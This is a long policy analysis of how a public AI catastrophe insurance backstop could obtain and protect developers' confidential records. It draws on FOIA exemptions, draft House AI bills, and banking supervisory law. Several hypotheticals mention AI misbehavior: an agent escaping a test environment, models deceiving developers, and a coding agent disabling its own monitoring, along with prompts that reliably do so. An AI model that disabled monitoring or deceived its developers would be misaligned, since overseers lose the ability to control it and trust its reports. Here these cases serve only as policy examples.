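The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) is a federal body that pays pensions, up to legal limits, when a private company's pension plan fails. Section 4010 of the pension law ERISA requires companies with badly underfunded plans to file yearly financial reports. A company that doesn't report faces a daily fine, but its workers keep their guarantee, and Congress has barred the PBGC from withdrawing the basic guarantee even when premiums go unpaid. Fining the developer while keeping the cover in place would also suit an AI backstop, because the victims of an AI disaster would have had no part in the developer's failure to disclose.

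Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the Treasury shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks that it has certified. Insurers in the covered lines of business must take part, and the Treasury can fine those that break the rules. The program charges no premium in advance, so the Treasury doesn't have to set a price for each insurer. It collects data to judge how well the program works, and for that it can rely largely on totals that don't identify anyone. An AI underwriter with only such totals could measure the market but could not tell a careful developer from a reckless one.

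The federal crop insurance program lets private insurers and others design new policies and submit them to its board. If the board approves one, the government supports its sale to farmers and can reimburse the applicant's development costs. The board can reject a submission that lacks the necessary evidence. The program's special confidentiality protection ends on approval, which makes sense because other insurers may sell the policy and need to know its terms. Rival AI developers have no comparable need to know a training method, so ending protection at a similar point would discourage developers from applying.

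The SAFETY Act of 2002 encourages companies to sell antiterrorism technology by limiting what they would owe after an attack. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews the technology and decides how much insurance the seller must carry, and that amount caps the seller's liability. Unlike a backstop, this cap can leave victims with less money.

The act's treatment of dishonesty is still a useful model. Certification, the strongest form of protection, gives the seller a presumptive defense in court. A plaintiff can defeat that defense by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when it submitted information to the department. A seller that lies to the department therefore risks losing the defense when it is sued. Protection can also end if the seller significantly changes the technology without approval, a rule that would matter even more for AI models.

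| Scheme | Trigger | Material supplied | Confidentiality clause | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBGC reports under ERISA section 4010 | Generally, a plan less than 80 percent funded, or more than $1 million in missed contributions or outstanding funding waivers | Plan assets and liabilities; financial statements for the corporate group | Exempt from FOIA; the PBGC may not make the material public | Relevant administrative or court proceedings; Congress |
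| Terrorism Risk Insurance Program | Participation, which is compulsory for insurers in covered lines | Premiums, prices, locations of insured property, share of customers buying cover, private reinsurance | Where possible, an outside firm collects the data and removes insurers' identities; submission does not waive privilege | FOIA and its usual exemptions still apply; the Treasury may share data with state insurance regulators |
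| Crop insurance submissions under section 508(h) | An applicant asks the board to approve a new policy | Policy wording, premium rates and supporting data | Confidential commercial information under FOIA until approval | After approval, only FOIA's ordinary business exemption; the applicant's consent |
| SAFETY Act applications | A seller applies for liability protection | Technical and test data, safety analyses, insurance details | DHS rules restrict disclosure and use, and commit the department to claim all appropriate FOIA exemptions | Other laws, final court orders, written authorization or the applicant's consent |

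None of these schemes combines the PBGC's complete exemption from FOIA with the terrorism program's protection of privilege, but an AI statute could. It could also copy the PBGC's trigger, requiring little information from most developers and more from any that showed a defined warning sign, such as an agent escaping from a test environment.

### The verifier clause in Congress

Members of Congress have drafted a detailed rule, unrelated to insurance, on access to developers' records. It first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private reviewer. The verifier would assess the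 developer's safety practices every six months and report to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Under section 112(d), the developer must give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for its work. The developer may impose security protocols, access limits and confidentiality requirements, but only if they are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

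The verifier's duty to report limits on its access may be the most useful part for an underwriter. A verifier that had seen only summaries of a developer's incidents would have to disclose that, and the underwriter could charge for the uncertainty. But a verifier can report only the limits it knows about, and even unredacted records can be incomplete, as OpenAI's first set of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation was.

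The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether a request is necessary or a restriction is narrow. The verifier could report the dispute or refer it to the Attorney General, who could sue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for refusing one request for a year. If the withheld records would have raised the developer's premium from $40 million to $400 million, refusing would save it $360 million, almost as much as the maximum fine for that year.

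The draft is weaker on false answers. It sets a fine for a material misstatement or omission in the report the developer later sends to the Center, but none specifically for lying to the verifier. Prosecutors would have to rely on more general laws or argue that a false answer amounts to a denial of access. The Center's director could also demand the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials, but the draft doesn't list refusal among the violations that carry a fine. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance.

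The successor bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and that the House referred it to committee on July 23. The bill keeps the maximum fine, the right to unredacted access, the narrow-tailoring test and the duty to report limits, but it also leaves the same two gaps in the penalties.

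The new bill drops "access limitations" from the list of restrictions that a developer may impose on a verifier, which would make it harder for a developer to justify withholding a record altogether. The developer could still argue that requiring documents to be read in a secure room is a security protocol. The drafters presumably expected some limits, since they kept the duty to report them.

The bill also applies the clause to fewer companies. A developer would need a verifier only if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A public underwriter that relied on verifiers would have no report on a smaller developer, even one with a dangerous model.

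A larger group of developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. This requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers may stop these auditors from taking notes or copying documents, and may require them to work on the premises. The bill does not require these restrictions to be narrowly tailored. The auditors must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, but they do not have to list the limits on their access.

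The bill's changes to incident reporting matter to an underwriter collecting near misses. Under the June draft, a developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which includes any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The FRONTIER Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours but removes that category. It adds two categories, harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer would not have to report a safeguard failure that caused no harm, theft of the weights, loss of control or such deception.

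The bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk disclosure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what this provision targets. A state that set up its own AI backstop might therefore be unable to compel disclosure, and would have to seek it from developers that applied for cover.

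### Relying on a verifier's report

If the underwriter could rely on a verifier's report, most raw records could stay with the developer. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't give insurers the full report. The Commerce Department receives it, the Attorney General can request it, and the public gets a redacted version. A backstop statute would have to give the underwriter access to the full report.

Even the full report might be a poor guide to what premium to charge. The verifier judges whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two models each bring society $10 billion of benefits a year and could each cause a $60 billion disaster. The annual chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 for one model and 1 in 100 for the other, so their expected harms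 are $60 million and $600 million a year. Both pass easily, but if taxpayers would owe $39.5 billion after either disaster, the break-even annual premiums are $39.5 million and $395 million.

The verifier might also miss the losses that matter most for a backstop. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons assistance, escape from human control, and cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a faulty update made a model corrupt the accounts of 5,000 businesses, the damage could exceed $50 billion without fitting any of these categories. The verifier would have no duty to estimate the chance of such a failure or how many customers it would affect at once.

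The reports would still be useful evidence of whether safeguards work. A verifier must also report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, and the underwriter could use that report to trigger a change in the premium. To make the reports more useful for pricing, the underwriter could require the verifier to answer a few extra questions, such as how likely a loss is to reach the government's layer and how many customers use the same version of a model. It could then check the answers against a small random sample of the supporting records.

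With these additions, an underwriter could probably rely on a verifier for most of its evidence about training and safeguards, but not for deployment totals or claims.

### Who chooses the verifier

Under both House texts, the developer chooses and hires its own verifier. Weil objects that verifiers would compete for business by being lenient. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which faced similar pressure because securities issuers could shop for a favorable rating.

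Government licensing is meant to prevent lenient verification, but Weil argues that it brings back the problem private verification was supposed to solve. To catch a lenient verifier, officials would need enough expertise to check its technical judgments, and a government with that expertise would have much less reason to outsource verification.

Weil would have insurers evaluate AI developers, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. His precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894, backed by fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. An insurer could still hire an outside firm to evaluate a developer, but the firm would be working for a client that wanted accurate results.

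CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public license. It notes that Connecticut's new pilot program bars verifiers' staff from owning shares in or working for the companies they review, as would a pending Ohio bill. CSIS also argues that an insurer relying on a verifier's report still has its own money at risk, so it has a reason to notice if the report is too generous. CSIS's funder, Fathom, developed the verifier model and so has an interest in this side of the argument.

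Rules against owning shares don't fully answer Weil, because a verifier with no shares in a developer may still want next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act would also require the government to revoke a verifier's license if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Congress's audit office would report every year on verifiers' independence. But a catastrophe may not occur for decades, and until then a lenient verifier could be hard to distinguish from one with safe clients.

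The argument that insurers risk their own money is stronger, but it applies mainly to the private layers. Weil acknowledges that insurers could not pay for the most extreme catastrophes, so for those risks they have no more at stake than a paid auditor. A public backstop covers those losses, and its officials would be risking taxpayers' money.

The public underwriter could choose the verifier and pay it out of premiums, so that the verifier would gain nothing by pleasing the developer. But the underwriter's officials might also prefer a reassuring report, since refusing cover to a leading developer could be politically damaging. Assigning licensed verifiers at random would reduce the pressure to please either the developer or the officials, but only if enough verifiers could assess a frontier model. At first there might be only two or three, and each would probably see the confidential records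 of several competing developers.

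## Keeping the file out of freedom-of-information releases

A journalist, a rival developer or an accident victim's lawyer could ask the public underwriter for everything it holds on a named AI company. Requesters under FOIA don't have to give a reason, and they can publish whatever they receive. The underwriter would normally have 20 working days to answer. If it refused, the requester could sue. The judge would decide the matter afresh, and the underwriter would have to prove that the law allowed it to withhold the records.

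To withhold a record, the underwriter would need an exemption that covers it and, in most cases, evidence that release would cause foreseeable harm. It would also have to release any parts that it could safely separate from the exempt material. But FOIA applies only to "agency records", and some of the developer file might not qualify.

### Agency records

Under the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts*, a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it at the time of the request. The underwriter would count as an agency in most designs, since FOIA covers government corporations as well as departments. If the government appointed a private company as its agent, some records might fall outside FOIA, but the law would still cover records that a contractor manages for an agency.

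Whether the underwriter keeps a copy of a record or only inspects it can affect whether the record must be released. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors asked for the raw data from a government-funded diabetes study. The government had a right to obtain the data but had never used it, and the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. A log that the underwriter's staff read at the developer's offices and leave there would therefore probably be safe from release, even if the insurance contract let the underwriter demand a copy.

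The protection is not certain, because courts also consider how far officials have used a document. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, held that requested documents at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were not agency records, because nobody at the federal agency running both companies had read or relied on them. An underwriter that had used a log to set a premium could not make that argument, although it could still argue that it had never obtained the log.

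The underwriter's staff also create records when they take notes. An inspector who copies a developer's training schedule into a notebook has put it in a government file, so the underwriter should decide before a visit what its staff may write down.

### Exemption 4 and commercial secrets

The main protection for a business is Exemption 4. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, it covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that comes from a person and is "privileged or confidential". The term "person" includes companies but not the federal government.

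Under FOIA, "trade secret" has a narrower meaning than usual. Since 1983 the D.C. Circuit has limited the term to valuable secrets about how a company makes its product. That covers a training method but not a customer list, so most of the developer file would have to qualify as confidential commercial information instead. The courts have changed how they define "confidential."

In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the accounts of companies that ran concessions in national parks. The D.C. Circuit said that information was confidential if releasing it would probably "cause substantial harm to the competitive position" of the supplier or "impair the Government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future", as quoted in Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*.

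This test would have protected training methods better than incident records. Courts took competitive harm to mean harm from rivals' use of the information, not embarrassment. A developer that lost customers after an accident report was released might have had no claim under that part of the test.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a case about safety reviews that the nuclear industry had shared with its regulator, the D.C. Circuit limited the 1974 test to information that the government had compelled. For volunteered information, the government only had to show that the company would not customarily release it to the public. Courts generally treated information as compelled if a company had to supply it to get a government benefit, so a near-miss log would have had stronger protection if a developer volunteered it than if the developer supplied it as a condition of cover.

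The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in from food stamps. The trial judge accepted that releasing the figures might hurt the stores competitively, but not that the harm would be substantial. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association intervened and appealed.

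The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association, lost in the appeals court but won in the Supreme Court. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". Three justices would also have required that release cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, a milder version of the earlier harm requirement.

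The words "at least" leave open whether information stays confidential without a promise of privacy. The Court did not have to decide, because the government had promised the grocers privacy. Later that year, the Justice Department advised agencies that an assurance could be implied, and that a company would not lose its protection just because the agency was silent, unless the agency had signalled that it would publish. Lower courts have mostly avoided deciding the point. A public underwriter could avoid it too, by putting a written assurance in every application form and insurance contract. The assurance would satisfy the second half of the test, but it would not guarantee secrecy, since an agency can't contract out of FOIA.

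Satisfying the first half is up to the developer. If it has published a test result, or sent it to customers without asking them to keep it private, the underwriter can't call that result confidential. The underwriter would also have to compare each record with what the developer had already made public.

Later decisions have defined "commercial" more narrowly. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit considered a request for information about the companies that supply the federal government with pentobarbital, a drug used in executions. It held that information isn't commercial merely because its release could damage a business. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* reports that when the case returned to the trial court in 2024, the judge found that the suppliers' names were commercial because they revealed a sale. The judge also found that the contract terms were confidential because readers could combine them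 with public information to identify the suppliers.

An AI developer's safety tests would probably count as commercial, since they record how its product performs. An engineer's memo arguing that a release would be unethical is a harder case. The ruling on contract terms may matter more, because a public underwriter would have so few customers that outsiders could often work out which one an anonymous record described.

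### Foreseeable harm, part by part

Until 2016, an agency could usually withhold a record if an exemption covered it. Congress thought agencies were overusing the exemptions, so it amended FOIA to add the foreseeable-harm test. To withhold a record, an agency must now also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure.

The D.C. Circuit first explained the test fully in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI (2021). The court required "a focused and concrete demonstration" of how releasing the type of material at issue would damage the protected interest. Training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals (2024) advise officials to consider a record's "age, content, and character" and allow agencies to argue by category, as long as they don't rely on boilerplate.

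Judges disagree about which interest the test protects under Exemption 4. A federal judge in California ruled in 2019 that the interest is confidentiality itself, which any release destroys, so the test adds nothing. A judge in Washington ruled the same year that the government must show something like genuine harm to the supplier's economic or business interests, borrowing the phrase from the three dissenting justices. The federal appeals court in New York took a similar view in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about a drug company's trial data.

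Under the Washington and New York approach, the 2019 Supreme Court decision helped companies less than it first appeared to. Harm is no longer part of the definition of "confidential", but it is still considered in a separate step with a lower threshold. An underwriter would do well to have each developer write a short statement of harm when it submits a record, describing what a rival could do with the record and for how long. The underwriter's lawyers would struggle to reconstruct this two years later, when a training method described in the record might already be widely known.

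The difference between volunteered and compelled information also matters here. Stronger powers of access weaken one of the usual arguments for secrecy, that releasing one incident log would stop developers from supplying others. The underwriter can't easily argue this if the law requires developers to supply the logs.

Finally, the underwriter has to release any part of the file that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. According to the Department of Justice's description of *Rudometkin v. United States*, the D.C. Circuit in June 2025 accepted the government's predictions of harm, although they read like boilerplate, because the harm was obvious. The court still sent the case back because the government had not shown that it had released everything it could.

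### Exemption 8 and the HSBC report

Exemption 8 looks more promising because courts have read it very broadly. It protects anything contained in, or related to, an examination report prepared for an agency that regulates or supervises "financial institutions". A file about an AI developer's risks resembles a bank examiner's file, but the developer sells access to software rather than taking deposits, making loans or looking after other people's savings. In the 2022 ruling summarized in the Department of Justice's *Leopold v. DOJ*, the court treated the status of the bank HSBC and its supervisor, the Federal Reserve, as settled. A developer and its underwriter couldn't count on the same treatment.

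The underwriter might have a better claim to Exemption 8 for reports on the private insurers in the lower layers of the tower. Congress could also extend the exemption, as it did for the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2010, when it declared that every entity the commission supervises under the main securities exchange law counts as a financial institution for this purpose. But the long dispute over a report on HSBC shows that even a record fully covered by Exemption 8 is not automatically secret.

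In 2012 HSBC accepted responsibility for failures in its controls against money laundering. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charges if the bank reformed, and an independent monitor checked its progress. The monitor's 2015 report ran to more than a thousand pages. John Gleeson, the judge overseeing the agreement, thought the public could see a redacted version, but an appeals court overruled him on other grounds. A journalist, Jason Leopold, requested the report under FOIA in 2019.

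The trial court let the Justice Department withhold the whole report. Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Leopold v. United States Department of Justice*, Rogers (2024) said that even if Exemption 8 covered every page, the court should have required the department to explain what harm would follow from releasing each portion and why Gleeson's redactions were not enough. She also rejected the argument that a redacted report would lack context, because missing context isn't a harm that Exemption 8 guards against. An agency may withhold the remainder only if the redactions would leave it with "minimal or no information content".

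Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then read the redacted report himself. His January 2026 opinion in *Leopold v. Department of Justice* addressed the government's arguments one at a time.

| Harm the government predicted | What the judge decided | Likely equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals would exploit gaps in the bank's controls | A few more redactions would remove the danger | Attackers exploiting a weak safeguard |
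| Competitors would benefit and public confidence would suffer | More redactions at most; the government had not shown that ten-year-old failings still threatened confidence | Rivals copying a method; customers leaving after an old incident |
| Bank employees would be less candid | Enough to withhold findings based on what employees had said, but not "mundane" parts such as the monitor's methods | Engineers being guarded about near misses |
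| Foreign regulators would stop cooperating | Enough to withhold the whole report | Foreign AI safety bodies refusing to share results |

Only the argument about foreign regulators justified withholding every page. It rested on a sworn statement from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which said it might refuse to share confidential information with American regulators if outsiders could obtain it through the courts. A public underwriter could make the same argument only for a file that drew on confidential foreign material.

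Contreras doubted that a partial release would make banks in HSBC's position far less cooperative, because HSBC had promised full cooperation on pain of prosecution. In the end he accepted a more modest version of the claim about candor, that employees would still answer a monitor's questions but more cautiously. This seems right for AI developers as well, since a compulsory backstop could force a developer to produce its incident log but not to write frank entries in it.

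Leopold has appealed, so the decision may not last. The Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce support the government in *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ D.C. Circuit*. Seven years after the original request, neither the requester nor the bank can be sure of the outcome. A developer deciding whether to apply for cover would find that discouraging even if it expected to win.

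### What Exemptions 1, 5 and 7 could add

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information about national defense or foreign policy. Government scientists who tested whether a model could help design a pathogen could probably classify their results. The government would have more trouble classifying results that a developer had produced on its own, because the rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Classification would also prevent any of the underwriter's staff without a security clearance from seeing the results.

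Exemption 5 covers the government's internal memos, including advice that officials give before a decision, but not a developer's submissions. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes to the Interior Department as internal, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests. For the same reason, a verifier's report is more likely to qualify if the underwriter hired the verifier than if the developer did.

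Exemption 7 applies to records compiled for law enforcement, and setting a premium isn't law enforcement. The exemption could protect parts of the file if prosecutors opened an investigation into a false application. It also covers law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life, and the D.C. Circuit has read "law enforcement" broadly enough to include preventing attacks. In 2014 the court let an agency withhold maps of the land that would flood if certain dams on the Mexican border failed. An underwriter could try the same argument for an evaluation that described how to make a weapon, though a court might see the underwriter as an insurer rather than a security agency.

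### Exemption 3 and a statute that forbids release

Congress can avoid most of these difficulties by passing a law that forbids release. Such a law qualifies under Exemption 3 if it leaves the agency no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of material to be withheld. The foreseeable-harm test doesn't apply, so the agency has to show only that the law qualifies and that it covers the record.

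A law passed after October 28, 2009 qualifies under FOIA's Exemption 3 only if it specifically cites the exemption's paragraph, section 552(b)(3) of title 5. Congress added this rule so that nobody could slip a secrecy clause into a long bill unnoticed.

Section 102(d) of the Great American AI Act discussion draft (U.S. House of Representatives, June 2, 2026) is a useful example. It covers information that a developer or evaluator gives to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It exempts this information from FOIA with the correct citation, forbids making it public without the supplier's consent, and limits its use in regulating the supplier. A requester could not get the information released by arguing that it was old or harmless.

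But section 102(d) protects only what the Center receives "pursuant to subsection (c)", which lists the director's duties in 27 entries, including evaluating AI systems, studying their risks and running the system of licensed verifiers. A developer that let the Center test an unreleased model would probably have full protection for what it handed over.

Incident reports probably fall outside this protection. Developers would submit them under section 111, which has its own reporting mechanism, and subsection (c) doesn't mention receiving them. Section 111 requires the director to restrict the reports to staff who need them and to guard against unauthorized access, but it doesn't exempt them from FOIA. A developer's lawyer could argue that the protection should cover incident reports too, because one of the Center's founding purposes is to help companies "share information with the government".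 That argument is weak because the purpose appears in subsection (a) rather than (c), and the draft elsewhere treats the duties in section 111 as separate from those in section 102.

The reports would then be protected mainly by Exemption 4. There is a reasonable argument that it applies, since section 111 says developers submit the reports "confidentially", which sounds like the assurance of privacy in the Supreme Court's test. But the director would have to show foreseeable harm from releasing each part withheld, and could not easily argue that release would stop developers from sending reports the law required.

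Section 112(o) exempts the verifiers' reports from "section 552", the whole of FOIA, but does not cite paragraph (b)(3). A court that applied the 2009 rule strictly could find that the clause isn't a valid exemption. The government would reply that one Congress can't dictate the wording of a later one, and that Congress plainly intended to exempt the reports. It could also rely on section 102(d), because reviewing verifiers' reports is among the duties in subsection (c). The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "(b)(3)" to the citation.

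Copies held by state officials are less protected from disclosure. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both kinds of report, and their offices are subject to state public-records laws rather than FOIA. Neither the access limits for incident reports nor the exemption in section 112(o) mentions those laws, so a requester denied under FOIA could seek the same reports from a state attorney general's office.

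The protection in Section 102(d) would also expire three years after enactment, along with the rest of the section, and the draft doesn't say what would happen to information the Center already held. This is a serious flaw for insurance because claims can arrive years after a policy ends, and the underwriter would still need the file after the protection had lapsed.

A backstop statute could keep the strong core of section 102(d) and fix the rest. It should explicitly cover incident reports and insurance applications, apply to copies wherever they are, and remain in force after the program ends. It should also protect the developer's information after the underwriter has copied it into another document. The draft helps by protecting "information" rather than records, but it would be better to state this protection explicitly.

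### A training recipe, a failed test and a risk memo

A training recipe is the easiest of these documents to protect. It describes how a company makes its product, so it is a trade secret even under FOIA's narrow definition, and the underwriter could briefly explain that releasing it would save a rival months of experiments. A few parts might still be releasable, such as an estimate of computing power that the developer had already published. The case for secrecy weakens as the method ages or competitors discover it independently, although the recipe's age would not matter under a statute like section 102(d).

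A failed internal evaluation is a harder case. Suppose a 60-page report shows that a coding agent disabled its own monitoring in 8 percent of trials. The developer kept the report private and gave it to the underwriter under a written assurance, so it is probably confidential commercial information. Whether its release would cause foreseeable harm is less clear. Customers might leave if they learned of the result, but courts did not count embarrassment as competitive harm under the 1974 test. Judges who now require harm to economic or business interests have not settled whether embarrassment counts.

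Exemption 4 also does not cover danger to the public. If 12 of the 60 pages contained prompts that reliably disabled the monitoring, the most important reason to withhold them would be that attackers could use them, which is not a commercial interest. The underwriter would have to describe how such attacks would damage the developer's business, or persuade a court that Exemption 7 applies. It might end up withholding the 12 pages but releasing the failure rate, the number the developer most wants to hide.

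That might help the public but hurt the underwriter, because the next developer might stop writing such reports. A statute could keep a failed test confidential for a fixed period, perhaps until the developer had repaired the fault and a year had passed. The developer would then know when to expect publication, instead of guessing how a judge would rule.

Exemption 4 doesn't protect the underwriter's own risk memo as a whole, because the government wrote it. It still protects the developer's figures in the memo, but the analyst's estimates and recommendations depend on Exemption 5. That exemption protects advice given before the decision, such as an analyst's recommendation of a $400 million premium. It doesn't protect the final decision, and the memo loses its Exemption 5 protection if the underwriter adopts it as the official explanation.

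Officials would still have to explain how release would cause harm, which agencies often do badly. Mulvey (2024), in *Court opinions issued Oct. 29-31, 2024*, describes a case over two Defense Intelligence Agency emails about official travel. The emails met the technical requirements of Exemption 5, but the agency had not adequately explained how releasing them would inhibit later discussions. An underwriter could probably give a better explanation. It might point to upcoming negotiations and say that analysts would soften their judgments of a developer if they expected its shareholders to read them. The protection for advice also ends once a memo is 25 years old, which could matter for a program with one claim in a century.

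A clause modeled on section 102(d) would protect the developer's figures in the memo but not the analyst's opinions, because the developer didn't provide those. A drafter who wanted to protect risk ratings would have to include them explicitly.

### The public's claim to know

Taxpayers have a strong claim to information about a risk they insure. In the earlier example of a $60 billion disaster, they would owe $39.5 billion, and they would want to know beforehand whether the premium was reasonable and whether the underwriter had examined the developer carefully. Outside scrutiny would also help the underwriter, which may go decades without a claim, because criticism from other experts is one of the few ways it could learn that its methods were wrong.

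The White House's 2026 plan for testing frontier models has already raised this issue. According to Semafor, officials discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of new models. Developers would submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and the White House doesn't plan to publish the details. AI safety advocates have criticized the secrecy, and Semafor's columnist concedes that the government doesn't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

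He defends the arrangement anyway. He thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose is to give the government early warning of what models can do. Some of that knowledge could be useful for offensive hacking, and any government would want to keep it private.

That is a fair reason to hide particular attack techniques, but a poor one for hiding the whole method. Taxpayers who are about to insure a model would especially want to know if the government doesn't yet know how to judge its safety. The comparison with banks also favors openness. Congress created Exemption 8 mainly because a harsh examination report could start a run by depositors. An AI developer has no depositors, and although customers or investors might leave after a bad report, they would be reacting to a real risk.

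Developers would answer that publicity makes them less willing to disclose, and the Leopold decision gives this some support. Congress can meet part of the public's claim by reading the file itself, without testing whether publicity deters disclosure. Under the nuclear rules, as published by FindLaw, the exemptions expressly do not authorize withholding information from Congress. But a closed committee hearing does little to help outside researchers.

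Under section 43 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, an authority may withhold trade secrets and commercially damaging information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 has no such balancing test. Section 41, which covers information that someone else supplied in confidence, has no balancing test of its own, but judges consider the public interest when deciding whether release would be a breach of confidence. Section 44, like Exemption 3, covers information that other laws forbid authorities to disclose. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, to request only data that they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It mainly governs how authorities handle information, while separate EU and national laws determine what the public may request.

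An American backstop statute could list in advance what the underwriter must publish, and protect the rest firmly. The list might look like this.

| What the underwriter could publish | What the public would learn | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Names of covered developers, their retentions and the limits of their cover | The most that taxpayers could owe | Nothing |
| The pricing method | Whether outside experts think it is sound | Test questions that developers could train for |
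| Total premiums and total expected losses | Whether the program is a subsidy | Individual premiums |
| The kinds of records inspected, and any requests refused | How much weight the assessment can bear | The contents of the records |
| Counts of incidents by type and severity | Whether the risk is growing | Developers' names and unrepaired flaws |
| Old assessments, after perhaps five years | Whether the underwriter's judgments were right | Training methods that are still valuable |

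Publishing a developer's individual premium would nearly reveal the underwriter's assessment of its safety. If the government's layer is $39.5 billion and the annual premium is $395 million, anyone can infer a 1 in 100 annual chance of disaster, assuming that the government charges a break-even price and a disaster uses up the whole layer. A public price would help careful developers win customers, in addition to the discount they receive, but plaintiffs would quote it in lawsuits and developers would fight their assessments. For a new program that still depends on candid answers from developers, these drawbacks would outweigh the benefit.

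Publishing only total premiums is safer, but a total can still reveal information about individual developers. Suppose three careful developers each pay $40 million a year and two riskier ones each pay $400 million, for a published total of $920 million. A careful developer can subtract its own premium and learn that the other four pay $220 million on average, so at least one of them is much riskier than it is. The problem, which also arose in the pentobarbital case, gets worse as the number of companies falls. If the program had only two members, each could calculate the other's premium exactly.

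The discussion draft also relies on totals. It would have the director publish periodic summaries of the verifiers' findings, with redactions for trade secrets, national security and public safety. From January 2028, the director would also send Congress and the president an annual report of anonymized incident data, but the draft doesn't require anyone to publish it. A backstop statute could require publication while letting the underwriter combine several years or types of incident whenever a single count would identify a developer.

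## How banking law protects supervisory information

Banking is the closest working model for a public underwriter because American bank regulators have long kept confidential files on private companies, and one regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), also uses those files to price insurance. The FDIC repays depositors, generally up to $250,000 each, when a bank fails, and it supervises many state-chartered banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the remaining state banks and the companies that own banks.

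Examiners from these agencies read a bank's records, question its managers and write a report. They also give the bank a CAMELS rating, a score from 1 (best) to 5 based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The report and the rating are confidential supervisory information (CSI), the non-public records that regulators make or obtain in supervising a bank.

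### The bank's records and the regulator's copy

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) has proposed revised disclosure rules that would tie the definition of confidential supervisory information (CSI) to the Freedom of Information Act. A record would qualify if the agency could withhold it under the Act's Exemption 8, or under Exemption 5 because of the bank examination privilege. The OCC's examples include examination reports, letters from supervisors, investigation files and internal memos. A report remains CSI even after the bank closes.

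A bank's own records are usually not confidential supervisory information (CSI) while they stay with the bank. The OCC would exclude a record that the bank created for its own business purposes and keeps in its own files, unless the bank prepared it for a regulator or it repeats a regulator's feedback. For example, a business plan on the bank's computers is not CSI, but the copy the bank gives to an examiner is.

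Under a similar rule, an AI developer that caught its coding agent disabling its own monitoring could publish its internal report or show it to a customer. The underwriter could not release its copy, and neither party could freely release the underwriter's opinion of the report. A plaintiff could still demand the original from the developer, because the rule protects the government's copy but not the underlying facts.

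Some documents mix a company's own information with the regulator's. A developer's board minutes might describe a software fault and record that the underwriter considers the repair inadequate. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), a law firm's memo, criticizes the bank proposals for leaving the treatment of such documents unclear. An AI statute could restrict only the passages that reveal the underwriter's views.

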